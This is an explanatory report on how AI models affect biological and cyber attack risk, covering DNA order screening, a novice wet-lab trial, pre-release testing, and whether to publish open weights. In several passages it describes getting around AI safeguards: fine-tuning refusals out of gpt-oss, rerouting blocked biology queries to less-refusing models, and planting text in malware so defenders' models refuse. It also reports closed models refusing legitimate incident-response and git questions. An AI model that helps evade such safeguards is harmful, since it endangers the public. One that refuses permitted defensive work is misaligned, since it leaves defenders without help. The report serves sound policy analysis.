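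The researchers also tested whether the screening software could recognise the redesigned proteins from orders containing only pieces of their sequences. Two of the four screening tools did so reliably without further changes, and newer versions of the other two improved on the originals. The researchers concluded that updated screening is effective against the protein design tools in wide use today.

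They did not expect this to last. As design tools improve, working proteins may look less and less like the originals, until comparing them with known sequences is no longer useful. The software would then have to predict what a sequence does. Researchers have begun to develop such systems, but Wittmann and colleagues report that none is ready for use.

Stricter matching is a poor substitute because it also flags more harmless orders. *Red-teaming as an imperative for strengthening synthetic nucleic acid screening* reports that in a test of BLAST, the standard program for comparing sequences, an average of 34% of results wrongly indicated a similarity to a pathogen or toxin. If too many alarms are false, the staff who check them may become careless or the supplier may loosen its settings.

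### What the update shows about defence

The team needed ten months to develop the fix and distribute it to suppliers around the world, according to Microsoft's *Researchers find and help fix a hidden biosecurity threat*. That is nearly as long as Moderna took to get from a genetic sequence to an authorised vaccine, though the team worked in secret and was not responding to an emergency. They took from computer security their procedure for disclosing the flaw.

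In one respect this was a fairer test of equal access than Project Glasswing, because anyone could already use the same kind of design tools to attack. The defenders still did well, but they found the weakness first, and there is no sign that an attacker was trying to exploit it.

The fix could spread quickly because it was a software update, so nobody had to run a trial, build a factory or persuade millions of people to accept an injection. The case suggests that defenders can respond well when a biological attack has to pass through a computer system they control. We can infer little from it about how well they would respond once a disease was spreading.

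Screening also depends on every DNA supplier taking part. A supplier that does not screen endangers everyone, because an attacker can order from it, whereas a hospital that leaves its computers unpatched endangers mainly itself and its patients. Partial screening is like Garfinkel and Dafoe's wall along half a border. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, who agree to screen their orders, account for only about 80% of the market.

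Suppliers that do screen can also make mistakes. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers fulfilled an order containing sequence from the 1918 influenza virus. The test did not involve AI, so better software for recognising redesigned proteins would not by itself fix the problem.

### Where screening is still voluntary

*Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* notes that Britain, the United States, New Zealand and the European Union have all put forward guidance or legislation on screening. But according to the Belfer Center, the American rules improve screening for federally funded research without binding all private suppliers. The center wants suppliers to verify their customers, keep their lists of dangerous sequences up to date and look for split orders. It also wants mandatory reporting. Without reporting, a customer turned away by one company can try another,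 which may never hear about the first attempt.

Amodei supports mandatory screening to add to safeguards on AI models, not replace them. Screening would also do little to stop a government that can make its own DNA. According to Ticong, Drew Endy of Stanford University warned that focusing too much on flaws in the software could distract from the larger threat of secret state weapons programmes.

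## How much do AI models help with a biological attack?

AI models now answer written questions about laboratory virology better than specialists do. But in the largest public trial of whether models help beginners in a real laboratory, researchers did not detect a clear benefit. The trial used models from mid-2025 and left out trained scientists, who may get more from a model than beginners do.

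### What an attack requires

A biological attacker needs knowledge of what to make and how, hands-on laboratory skill, materials and equipment, and a way to deliver the agent. A language model can supply much of the knowledge. It can help with laboratory skill only indirectly, for example by suggesting what went wrong in a failed experiment based on a photograph. It can also give advice about materials and delivery, but someone still has to obtain and handle the materials, and DNA suppliers screen orders to try to keep dangerous ones from attackers.

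Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, had tried to make biological weapons in the early 1990s. It had money, its own laboratories and members with scientific training. The cult sprayed what it had made in and around Tokyo several times, but nobody is known to have died from it. In one attempt, it used a harmless strain of bacteria and its sprayer worked badly. A knowledgeable adviser might have warned the cult about the strain, but it would still have needed to obtain a dangerous one and build equipment that worked.

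A simple formula shows how much knowledge alone can add. Let K, H, M and D be the attacker's chances of getting the knowledge, the hands-on work, the materials and the delivery right. If these are independent, the chance that the attack succeeds is

P = K × H × M × D

A model that supplied perfect knowledge would raise K to 1, so it could multiply P by at most 1/K. Suppose, for illustration, that a beginner has a 20% chance of getting each of the four right. P is then 0.16%, and perfect knowledge would raise it to 0.8%. The beginner would be five times as likely to succeed, but would still fail more than 99 times in 100. A virologist who already had a 90% chance of knowing what to do would become only about 11% more likely to succeed. The increase could be larger if the virologist wanted to make something nobody has made before, because K may then be low even for an expert.

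### A trial with beginners

If a model can also teach laboratory skill, it raises H as well as K. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested both effects. They recruited 153 people in the Boston area with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the volunteers had 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory.

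The researchers randomly assigned 77 of the volunteers to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. The other 76 could use only the internet. Everyone had the same five tasks, which together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, but with a harmless virus. The core of the process was to grow cells, assemble DNA and produce the virus. Nobody told the volunteers how to do any of this, and the staff who assessed their samples did not know who had used a model.

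| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Grew cells successfully | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Grew cells successfully, among those who attended nearly every session | 79.7% | 62.5% |
| Core tasks: what the researchers had assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Core tasks: what experts and forecasters had predicted | 27.0% | 12.0% |

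The difference in the first row is one person, which is too small to suggest that models made the volunteers perform worse. The trial also could not rule out a substantial benefit, because so few people in either group finished. Hong and colleagues calculated that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling in a volunteer's odds of completing the core tasks.

They pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, which suggested that people with models are about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind. The 95% interval runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect (1.0) and a small reduction in success, though the analysis put the chance that models help at about 85%. The estimate is for a single task, so we can't read it as the factor by which models make an attack more likely.

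Other results also suggested a modest benefit. Hong and colleagues divided the work into 22 steps, and the volunteers with models were ahead at 21 of them. They also successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave them wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong reagents, so although they asked for materials earlier than the other volunteers, they were no more likely to ask for the right ones.

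As the weeks passed, the volunteers with models came to think less of the models' help, while those without became more convinced that a model would have helped them. Both groups said YouTube was the most useful resource.

The trial covers only part of what an attacker would have to do. The researchers provided the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and did not ask anyone to combine the tasks into a single project or test delivery. The trial was independent of any single developer, but one of its funders was the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI companies. The Forum had a seat on the advisory board and gave input on the design, but had no authority over it.

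### Why models do better on written tests

Hong and colleagues chose their models partly for their scores on the Virology Capabilities Test, which the biosecurity organisation SecureBio created in 2025. Its questions are about solving practical problems in virology experiments, and they often include an image of the result. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* explains that the test's creators wanted questions whose answers nobody could find online, including many that rely on tacit knowledge, which people usually gain by working in a laboratory. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions from their own specialities, and the leading models scored higher.

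The test compares a model with an expert, while the trial compared beginners who had a model with beginners who did not. A model can outperform an expert on the test without helping beginners much in the trial. Experts wrote the test questions, and they knew which details mattered and described them in the right terms. A beginner may not know which details to mention, and may not notice when the model's answer is wrong. Hong and colleagues also suggest that some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text, which would explain the popularity of YouTube.

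Errors also accumulate over a long project. If a model's advice is right 90% of the time and a project needs 20 pieces of advice, the chance that all 20 are right is about 12%. An expert would catch many of the mistakes, but a beginner may lose days before noticing one.

The experts' low scores are another reason to be careful with the comparison. A virologist who gets four in five questions wrong can still grow viruses in her job, because in the laboratory she can repeat an experiment or ask a colleague. A higher score than hers is therefore evidence that a model has a lot of knowledge, but not that it could replace her.

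*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of tests on its own model, describes the Virology Capabilities Test as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish. The developer left out the 172 of 279 questions that include images, so its scores are not comparable with scores on the full test.

The written tests are still worth considering. They may overstate what a beginner could do with a model, but the trial may understate it, since 40% of the volunteers with models never uploaded an image. Hong and colleagues thought that more skilled users might have gained more, but volunteers who used the models heavily were not clearly more successful at growing cells than those who used them little.

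### Stronger models and better tools

The strongest model in the trial, GPT-5, became available only about two weeks before the end, and developers have released many stronger ones since. Much of the outside evidence on these newer models comes from SecureBio, which tests OpenAI's models before release. SecureBio is independent of OpenAI but relies on it for early access.

SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 in April 2026 and reported that it scored higher than every human expert on its knowledge tests. The results were less conclusive when the model carried out longer tasks as an agent. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's next flagship beat all previously tested models on three benchmarks. But SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (December 2026) describes mixed changes and no clear increase in biological ability. Progress may have slowed, or these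 tests may have become too easy to show it.

SecureBio also found a weakness in GPT-6.2 Astra's safeguards. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate classifiers on its servers. With the classifiers off, an early version of the model rarely refused to help with evading screening, though versions with all the safeguards on always refused. OpenAI responded with a new version that refused every such request, before releasing the model to the public on 17 November.

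The non-profit SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and found it only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the dual-use biology tasks that SaferAI gave it.

CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, also tested GLM-5.2 and found that it blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the American models used for comparison. This result is milder than SaferAI's, perhaps because the two organisations asked different questions. CAISI judged the model's overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025. If its biological ability is also similar, anyone can now download a model at least as good as those that Hong's volunteers used. The trial suggests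 that such a model would give most beginners modest help at best, but it did not test a model as strong as GLM-5.2.

Models may also become more useful when people connect them to other software. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) warns that a general model combined with specialised biological tools may have abilities that do not show up when researchers test each separately. Hong's trial suggests this could matter for work with DNA sequences, where the volunteers' models often failed. Hong and colleagues note that systems built for biology have since made far fewer errors of this kind. Partly for this reason, they warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

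### Help for trained scientists

Developers worry that a model might let a beginner recreate a known weapon, or help a trained scientist make a pathogen more dangerous or design a new one. The trial provides little evidence about trained scientists, who have the laboratory skill that the volunteers lacked and can recognise bad advice.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reports that the company is confident its 2025 models were well below the level at which they could meaningfully help a sophisticated user with dangerous research. Anthropic therefore aimed its safeguards on those models mostly at beginners trying to recreate known weapons. It no longer gives the same assurance about its current models, and as a precaution it launched Claude Fable 5 with stronger safeguards that restrict a wide range of dual-use biology questions. This is Anthropic's own judgement,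 and it reflects uncertainty about the newer models rather than a finding that they can meaningfully help sophisticated users.

OpenAI has also begun to test whether its models can help with original research. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an internal test in which the model had to predict whether experiments would support particular hypotheses. OpenAI used 21 unpublished results from seven academics, so the model could not have learned the answers in training. Another evaluation, from Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory project with harmless organisms the model could carry out alone. The simulation could test the model's planning, but not whether the work would succeed in a real laboratory.

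Anthropic's September report also describes five cases in which people used Claude for research that could help someone develop biological weapons. All five involved working scientists in places where Anthropic does not offer its services. The company withheld their names and said it was not accusing them of intending harm.

| Subject of the research | What Claude contributed | What Anthropic's classifiers did |
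|---|---|---|
| Altering a virus spread by mosquitoes | Edited later research documents | Blocked work on the grant application |
| How bird flu adapts to mammals | Helped with planning, data analysis and writing over several weeks | Confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models |
| How relatives of the smallpox virus evade the immune system | Drafted a whole grant application in about an hour | Did not block it |
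| Venoms, with the stated aim of finding new medicines | Helped build a catalogue and a system for designing new molecules | Allowed most of it |
| Redesigning toxins | Helped with the research and with progress reports that kept the agents' identities vague | Allowed most of it |

The classifiers let the last two cases through by design, because they are meant to keep beginners away from known weapons, and these were experts working on new compounds. Anthropic concluded that a classifier cannot separate good uses from bad ones in such research, since the same experiments may lead to a medicine or a poison. The scientists also had ways around Anthropic's controls. Anthropic found the first case when a classifier blocked the request for help with the grant application, and its investigation then led to a platform that served dozens of researchers. The platform's operator regained access within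 days of being banned, then changed the platform to send biology questions to other models that were less likely to refuse.

These cases are good evidence that scientists who work with dangerous agents want to use the best models and will make an effort to get them, but weak evidence of how much the models help. Drafting a grant application in an hour saves time, but we do not know whether the experiments would have been worse without Claude. In the bird flu case, Anthropic judged the help to be limited and mostly clerical. None of the cases involved an attack, and Anthropic did not regard them as a sign that one was imminent.

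CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that the cases "provide evidence of capability", but Anthropic wrote this about its evaluations. It offered the cases as evidence of how people use models in practice.

Outsiders cannot check Anthropic's account while the names and details are secret. Its main recommendation is that providers offer the most advanced biological abilities only to users whose identity and institution they have verified. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this, since only the operator of a closed model can do it. But Anthropic also admits in the report that its classifiers missed or allowed much of the work, which reflects badly on its products.

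The five cases were also chosen for being among the most notable. Anthropic reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 separate research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

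## What does publishing the weights change?

Anthropic could investigate the scientists' platform and ban its operator because every request to Claude passed through the company's servers. It could not have done this with a model the operator had downloaded. A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up this control over all users, including security teams that are sometimes better off without that control.

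Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) list five differences between open and closed models in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Open models are available to more people, can be modified more freely and can run on users' own machines. Their developers cannot recall them and can do little to monitor their use. Attackers and defenders can both benefit from these differences.

### What attackers gain

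Attackers with a private copy of a model no longer risk losing their account in the middle of an operation, which happened to the hacking group GTG-1002 when Anthropic noticed it. They can also remove the model's trained refusals. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) did this to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from their own company, OpenAI, in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. The modified model refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its scores on general tests. Published weights also don't include the filters that run on a developer's servers.

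How much attackers gain from published weights depends on how well the safeguards on closed models work. Kapoor and colleagues warn against assuming that they work well, and note that users can sometimes undo them if the developer allows fine-tuning. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, reports that the Trump administration restricted two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in June 2026 after reports of a way round Fable's safeguards on cyber tasks. But a developer can repair a weak safeguard on a closed model for every user at once, which it can't do for copies of a published model that other people already have. Those copies may also become more dangerous if someone later trains them further or connects them to better tools.

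Attackers get full privacy only if they run the model on their own hardware. Many people run open models on computers rented from a hosting company. Kapoor and colleagues point out that companies that specialise in hosting models know which models their customers use, so developers could work with these companies to monitor misuse.

### What defenders gain

A hospital investigating a break-in may have to examine files that contain patient records, which it may not be allowed to send to an outside company. With an open model, it can analyse the files on its own machines. It can also fine-tune the model on its own software and logs without sharing them.

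A supplier also cannot withdraw a model once its weights are published. On 12 June 2026 the White House ordered that no foreign national, inside or outside the United States, should use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic responded by suspending both models for everyone, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) reports. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter asking the administration to reverse the decision, which they thought would weaken American cyber defences, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026).

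Defenders also avoid mistaken refusals. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton (2026) describes how Claude's new safeguards blocked him in April when he asked about patterns in the settings of git, a common programming tool. Such refusals are usually just a nuisance, but attackers can exploit them. The technology company WWT, which sells security services, reports in *Stop Defending at the Refusal Boundary* that some hackers now put text in their malware to make a defender's AI model refuse to analyse it. It is unclear how common this trick is.

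### The Hugging Face investigation

The best-known case of a mistaken refusal arose from a break-in at Hugging Face that began on 9 July 2026 and lasted about four days. The company's AI tools for sorting security alerts helped detect it. Investigators then had to submit large amounts of real attack code to a model to analyse the log of the intruder's actions.

The closed models that refused much of this work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). The investigators used GLM-5.2 instead, and Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the analysis took hours when it would usually have taken days. They ran the model on the company's own servers, so none of the stolen passwords and keys in the log left its systems.

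The case is good evidence that safeguards on closed models can hinder legitimate defence in an emergency. It doesn't show what happens when attackers have open weights too, because the intruder was a group of OpenAI's own closed models, running with reduced refusals for a test. An unreleased research model carried out most of the intrusion, according to OpenAI's technical report. The defenders coped using a model that was almost certainly weaker, perhaps because reading a log is easier than breaking into a company.

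Hugging Face's business depends on open models, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, has long opposed restrictions on them. He told Forlini, "Open models let us do that work without asking anyone's permission." The company was more cautious in its disclosure, saying that the episode was not an argument against safety measures on closed models. It advised defenders to have their own model ready before an attack.

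### Would vetted access have served as well?

OpenAI and Anthropic both had vetted-access programmes that might have prevented the refusals. In such a programme, the developer checks who a user is and then relaxes some safeguards for them. OpenAI started its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that in April OpenAI began extending it to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams, and added a model that refuses less often. Anthropic introduced a similar programme with Claude Opus 4.7. According to WWT, both programmes allow more analysis of malware, which is close to what Hugging Face needed.

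Hugging Face joined OpenAI's programme only after the break-in, as OpenAI (2026) confirmed. If it had joined earlier, it could probably have used a stronger model with fewer refusals. We can't be certain, because vetted users still have to follow rules against creating malware or stealing data, and a log full of attack code might have set off the remaining filters.

Even if the filters had let everything through, Hugging Face would have had to send the stolen passwords and keys to an outside company, and rely on that company and the American government to keep the service running. If the same break-in had happened in mid-June, a team that used Fable 5 would have had to find another model.

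Rob T. Lee, a former chief of research at SANS, a security training institute, thinks defenders should prepare an open model in advance: "An exception process is not a fallback; a tested model is." Because he co-wrote a study of the incident, he tells readers to discount his enthusiasm for it. SANS also points out that almost no defenders belong to a vetted programme.

But an open model needs preparation too. SANS warns that it takes weeks to get the computing capacity to run one approved and in place. Hugging Face had the hardware and staff who work with open models every day. A small hospital has neither, and may find it easier to hire a security firm that has vetted access.

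Vetted access would probably have solved the problem of refusals for a team that had already enrolled, but not those of confidentiality and dependence. An open model is therefore a useful backup even for organisations with vetted access. However, Hugging Face needed only a model good enough to read its logs, and GLM-5.2 had been available since June. Hugging Face's experience is a reason to keep such models available, but a weaker reason to publish every stronger one.

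### How far behind are open models?

In July 2026, Britain's AISI measured how far open models trailed closed ones and published the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* It tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, which it considered most likely to be the leading open models when they were released. The models had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, which ranged from exercises for people with little security training to problems for experts. They also attacked simulated networks, including The Last Ones, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

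| | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model with similar results on short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier |
| Closed model with similar results on The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.5, released just under 7 months earlier | None given (worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier) |
| Cost of one long run on a simulated network | $46 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) | $1.19 (Opus 4.5 and 4.6: $85) |
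| Cost of a short task that both models always solved | $6.12 (Opus 4.6: $15.17) | $0.28 (Opus 4.5: $12.50) |

AISI summarised the lag of open models as four to seven months. The lag had been six to ten months in its unpublished tests of open models released between January and September 2025. The long runs used 100 million tokens each.

The seven-month figure is less reliable than the four-month one because AISI has far fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones until about step 11 of 32 and then got stuck. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the hacking skill for the next step or the ability to carry out a long plan.

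AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. On the other hand, the closed models in the comparison came out before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which were among the largest advances AISI had seen. If the lag stayed the same, an open model as good as Mythos Preview would arrive between August and November 2026, but AISI warned that its results do not predict this. The results also do not cover biology.

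The costs are based on the developers' advertised prices, but AISI ran the open models through other providers and may have paid different amounts. V4-Pro also got less far than the models that cost more to run. Still, the prices suggest that running costs will stop fewer attackers than one might expect. At the rates in AISI's long runs, the 1.4 billion tokens used by Vapor Panda's planning agents would cost about $640 with GLM-5.2 and $17 with V4-Pro, though the price depends on how much of the text the model has already processed.

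### What an attacker needs besides the weights

A few days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert argued that people were exaggerating the danger of an open model with the same abilities. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, a post on his newsletter Interconnects, he wrote that an attacker would need the weights, the software that gives the model its tools, and enough computing power to run it.

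He guessed that Mythos Preview might have about eight trillion parameters (roughly the same thing as weights), compared with about one trillion for the largest open models of the time. He estimated that running a model of that size would take around 100 of Nvidia's H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day. He stressed that these were rough guesses, but if they are even approximately right, far fewer people could run such a model than could download it. He expected it to make the best attackers more powerful without turning every teenager into a serious threat.

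There is some evidence for this, since TeamT5 thought Kimi K3 was too expensive for Chinese hackers. But the $10,000 is the price of a whole system, which can serve many people at once. A hosting company can spread that cost over its customers and charge each by the token, as the providers in AISI's tests did. An attacker who rents gives up some privacy because the host might notice the misuse, though the host might be in a country whose authorities tolerate it.

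The software is less of an obstacle than it was in April, now that hackers have ARTEX. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest for individuals who want to run a very large model in secret and weakest for states, which can easily pay $10,000 a day.

The same costs limit defenders. If a very large open model is too expensive for most criminals to run privately, it is also too expensive for most hospitals, which then lose the main advantage of having the weights.

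Lambert also relied on open developers taking 6 to 18 months to match a closed model's capabilities, a delay he called a blessing. AISI's figures suggest that the delay in cyber is now about 6 months or less. Lambert had allowed for a shorter delay in this area, because developers can train a model to write code largely on public data. He conceded that the ability to carry out cyber attacks might turn out to make publishing a model morally questionable, and said he did not know how much of the world's software its defenders could repair in time.

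### How to measure what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues proposed six steps for estimating an open model's marginal risk, or what it adds to the risk from existing models and tools:

1. Identify the threat, including who would misuse the model, how, and with what resources.
2. Describe the risk that already exists without open models.
3. Describe the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, given those defences.
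5. Consider how easily defenders could adapt to the added risk, including by using open models themselves.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues tried the steps on two kinds of misuse and got opposite answers. One was automatically searching software for flaws, where they judged the marginal risk to be low. In early 2024 attackers already had good tools for this, defenders could use the same tools on their own systems, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no case in which attackers had successfully used an open model to do it.

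The other was making fake sexual images of real people. Photo-editing software had long made this possible, but open image models let people without skill do it, often on a phone, and many had already done so. Developers of closed models could block such requests, but users of open models could easily get round any restriction. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable and saw no easy defence.

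The sixth step is important because the assumptions can fail. The low estimate for software flaws was based on the assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and that the balance would not change dramatically as models improved. Both need rechecking now that models are much better at finding flaws and hackers have used DeepSeek's models in real attacks.

Kapoor and colleagues also used the steps to examine seven earlier studies of misuse, and found six of them incomplete. They concluded that these six did not show an increase in risk by themselves, but not that the studies were wrong. They also did not claim that their method was enough to decide whether to publish a model. It does not weigh the risks against the benefits, and it can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

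### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Before publishing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to measure the most harm someone could do with it. Developers had usually tested whether an open model refuses dangerous requests, but that shows little about what happens once someone removes the refusals. Wallace and colleagues therefore removed them and trained the model further to be as capable as possible in biology and cyber attacks.

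They began by specifying an attacker, which is the first of the six steps. They imagined a group with technical expertise and perhaps several million dollars' worth of computing, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. To assess the existing risk, they looked at what people could already get from other models, comparing gpt-oss with three open models from China and a version of o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, with its refusals removed.

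| | Biology | Cyber attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Compared with o3 | One point better on one of OpenAI's four tests and worse on the rest; about equal on SecureBio's tests | Worse on exercises; neither completed a simulated network without hints |
| Compared with open models | Usually the best, by small margins on most tests; 3–5 points ahead of DeepSeek's R1 on SecureBio's tests | Not tested |

OpenAI had earlier judged that o3 fell short of the level it calls "High", at which a model could meaningfully help beginners make known biological weapons. Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to open models' abilities in biology but would not substantially advance them. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

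Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison with open models probably exaggerates what gpt-oss added, because they did not give the Chinese models the same harmful training. They also acknowledge that a determined attacker might have got more out of gpt-oss than they did, because their training data was limited, their tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biological texts that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data.

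They did much less on the third and fifth steps. They measured marginal risk only by test scores and did not examine how well existing defences, such as DNA order screening, would work against attackers using a slightly better model. OpenAI was also judging its own product, although SecureBio helped with some of the tests. Still, the experiment was a clear improvement on counting refusals, because it tested the model attackers could make instead of the one OpenAI intended to publish.

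### Small steps and a rising baseline

A series of releases can add a great deal of risk even if each one adds little. Suppose that c₀ is the score of the best open model on some test of dangerous ability, and that developers publish a new model only if it raises the best score by m points or less. After n releases, the best score can be as high as

c₀ + n × m

Suppose the best open model scores 40, experts consider anything above 60 dangerous, and developers regard an increase of four points as small (these numbers are invented). Five releases that each add four points can bring the score to 60, and a sixth can raise it to 64. The sixth model's developer could truthfully say that it added no more than any of the others.

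Something like this may be happening in cybersecurity. In August 2025, gpt-oss could not complete any of OpenAI's simulated networks without hints, even after being trained for the task. Less than a year later, GLM-5.2 got about a third of the way through a different network, The Last Ones, unaided. We can't calculate the improvement from results on different networks, but the models anyone can download have clearly improved a lot.

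Comparing an open model only with closed models can also hide the risk of releasing it. An open model that always stays four months behind the best closed model will never be more capable than what already exists, so its marginal risk will always seem to be zero, even though each release makes an ability available without monitoring or server-side filters. OpenAI used o3 without refusals as a baseline to represent what an attacker might get out of a closed model by evading its safeguards, but this baseline becomes less suitable as those safeguards improve.

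Wallace and colleagues advised developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, since a series of releases that each add a little risk could gradually reach a high or critical level. In the example, an absolute limit of 60 would stop the sixth release.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (November 2026) notes that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with a baseline. It says a comparison at release cannot establish how much harm will follow, because people keep modifying the model. It recommends deciding in advance what would trigger a new evaluation. But it recommends the strictest testing for open models that surpass the best closed ones, and a model that stays a few months behind would never meet that condition.

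Defences can improve too, so a higher baseline does not always mean a higher risk. If developers keep checking their software with better models, an open model from 2026 may find few flaws in the programs of 2029. This protection is weaker in biology, because a virus that an old model can help someone grow will be just as dangerous in 2029 unless people have built better defences against it.

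## If AI favours defence, is open release safe?

Open release can be dangerous even if AI favours defence. Defenders may gain more than attackers overall, but some people may remain unprotected, protection may arrive too late, or a single catastrophe may outweigh many prevented crimes. Withholding a model can also be a mistake even if AI favours attack, because the most capable attackers may soon find a similar model elsewhere while many defenders go without one.

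### What an average can hide

Suppose cyber attacks cost large companies $10 billion a year and small organisations, such as clinics and schools, $2 billion (these numbers, like the others in this part and the next, are invented). A developer then publishes a strong model. Large companies use it to repair their software, and their losses fall to $6 billion. Criminals use it against small organisations that can't do the same, and those organisations' losses rise to $4 billion. Total losses have fallen from $12 billion to $10 billion, so defenders have gained more than attackers, but small organisations now lose twice as much.

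If the large companies spent half their savings on protecting or compensating the small organisations, nobody would be worse off. But publishing the weights does not oblige them to.

Some defenders will also get less from a free model than they expect. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding and fixing flaws, points out that users of open weights avoid the provider's fees but have to pay for computing, engineering and checking the results. Suppose a free model reports 1,000 flaws, of which 100 are real, and a paid model reports 120, including the same 100. At $200 per report, checking costs $200,000 for the free model and $24,000 for the paid one. The free model is then more expensive unless the paid one's fees exceed $176,000. An attacker has less checking to do, because one working flaw may be enough.

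Timing is another problem. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, cites early polling of experts suggesting that AI may favour attackers in cybersecurity in the short term, partly, Zhang argues, because defenders can't fully trust today's AI tools in the systems attackers are most likely to target. Suppose a release raises losses by $3 billion a year for two years and then lowers them by $2 billion a year. Society breaks even after five years and gains from then on. A government might reasonably accept this, but a clinic that went bankrupt in the first year would not benefit from the later savings.

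### Rare disasters and the worst domain

An average is least informative when the worst outcome is rare. Suppose publishing a model prevents $10 billion of cyber damage every year but adds a one-in-a-thousand annual chance of a pandemic that costs $20 trillion. Society would be better off in 999 years out of 1,000, but the pandemic's expected cost would be $20 billion a year, twice the benefit.

A few years without the pandemic would not show that the release was safe either. If the risk is one in a thousand each year, there is a 99% chance that the pandemic will not happen within ten years, so the release would probably look like a success for a long time.

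This matters for cybersecurity too, because a general model has skills in both software and biology. Someone who downloads it to check a hospital's software also gets whatever it can do in virology. If it favours defenders in software and attackers in biology, the developer has to decide whether the benefit to software security outweighs the biological risk.

The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with the open-weight developer Z.ai, recommends suspending a model's release whenever it crosses a "red line" in a particular domain, until the developer has evaluated it again. Under this rule, a model that crossed the line in biology would stay unpublished however useful it was to cyber defenders. The rule makes sense for irreversible harms, but a line set too low would deprive defenders of a useful tool because of a remote danger.

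Developers may be able to separate a model's cyber skills from its biological ones. The framework cites studies in which developers removed hazardous texts from the training data. The resulting models were much harder to retrain for harm and did no worse on unrelated tasks. However, a user can still give such a model the missing information when running it, and researchers do not yet know which texts produce which abilities. In Anthropic's July post, Amodei also mentions a modular way of training models that the company studied with AE Studio. If one of these methods works well enough, developers could publish a model's cyber skills without its biological ones, and the decision to release the cyber skills would no longer depend on the biological risk.

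### Could stronger closed models make up for it?

Some people expect open release to be tolerable because defenders will have better models than the published ones. Pilz, Heim and Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that the developers who spend most on computing will usually discover new capabilities first. These developers could use their lead for defence, for example by finding software flaws before attackers with weaker models can exploit them. But the paper also warned that attack might have such a large advantage in biotechnology that even superior models would not be enough.

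Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, was more optimistic. He thought that by the time someone published a dangerous model, perhaps in 2028, governments would have far more powerful AI systems, which would probably discover any terrorist group using that model to build a biological weapon. He said he was not confident about this.

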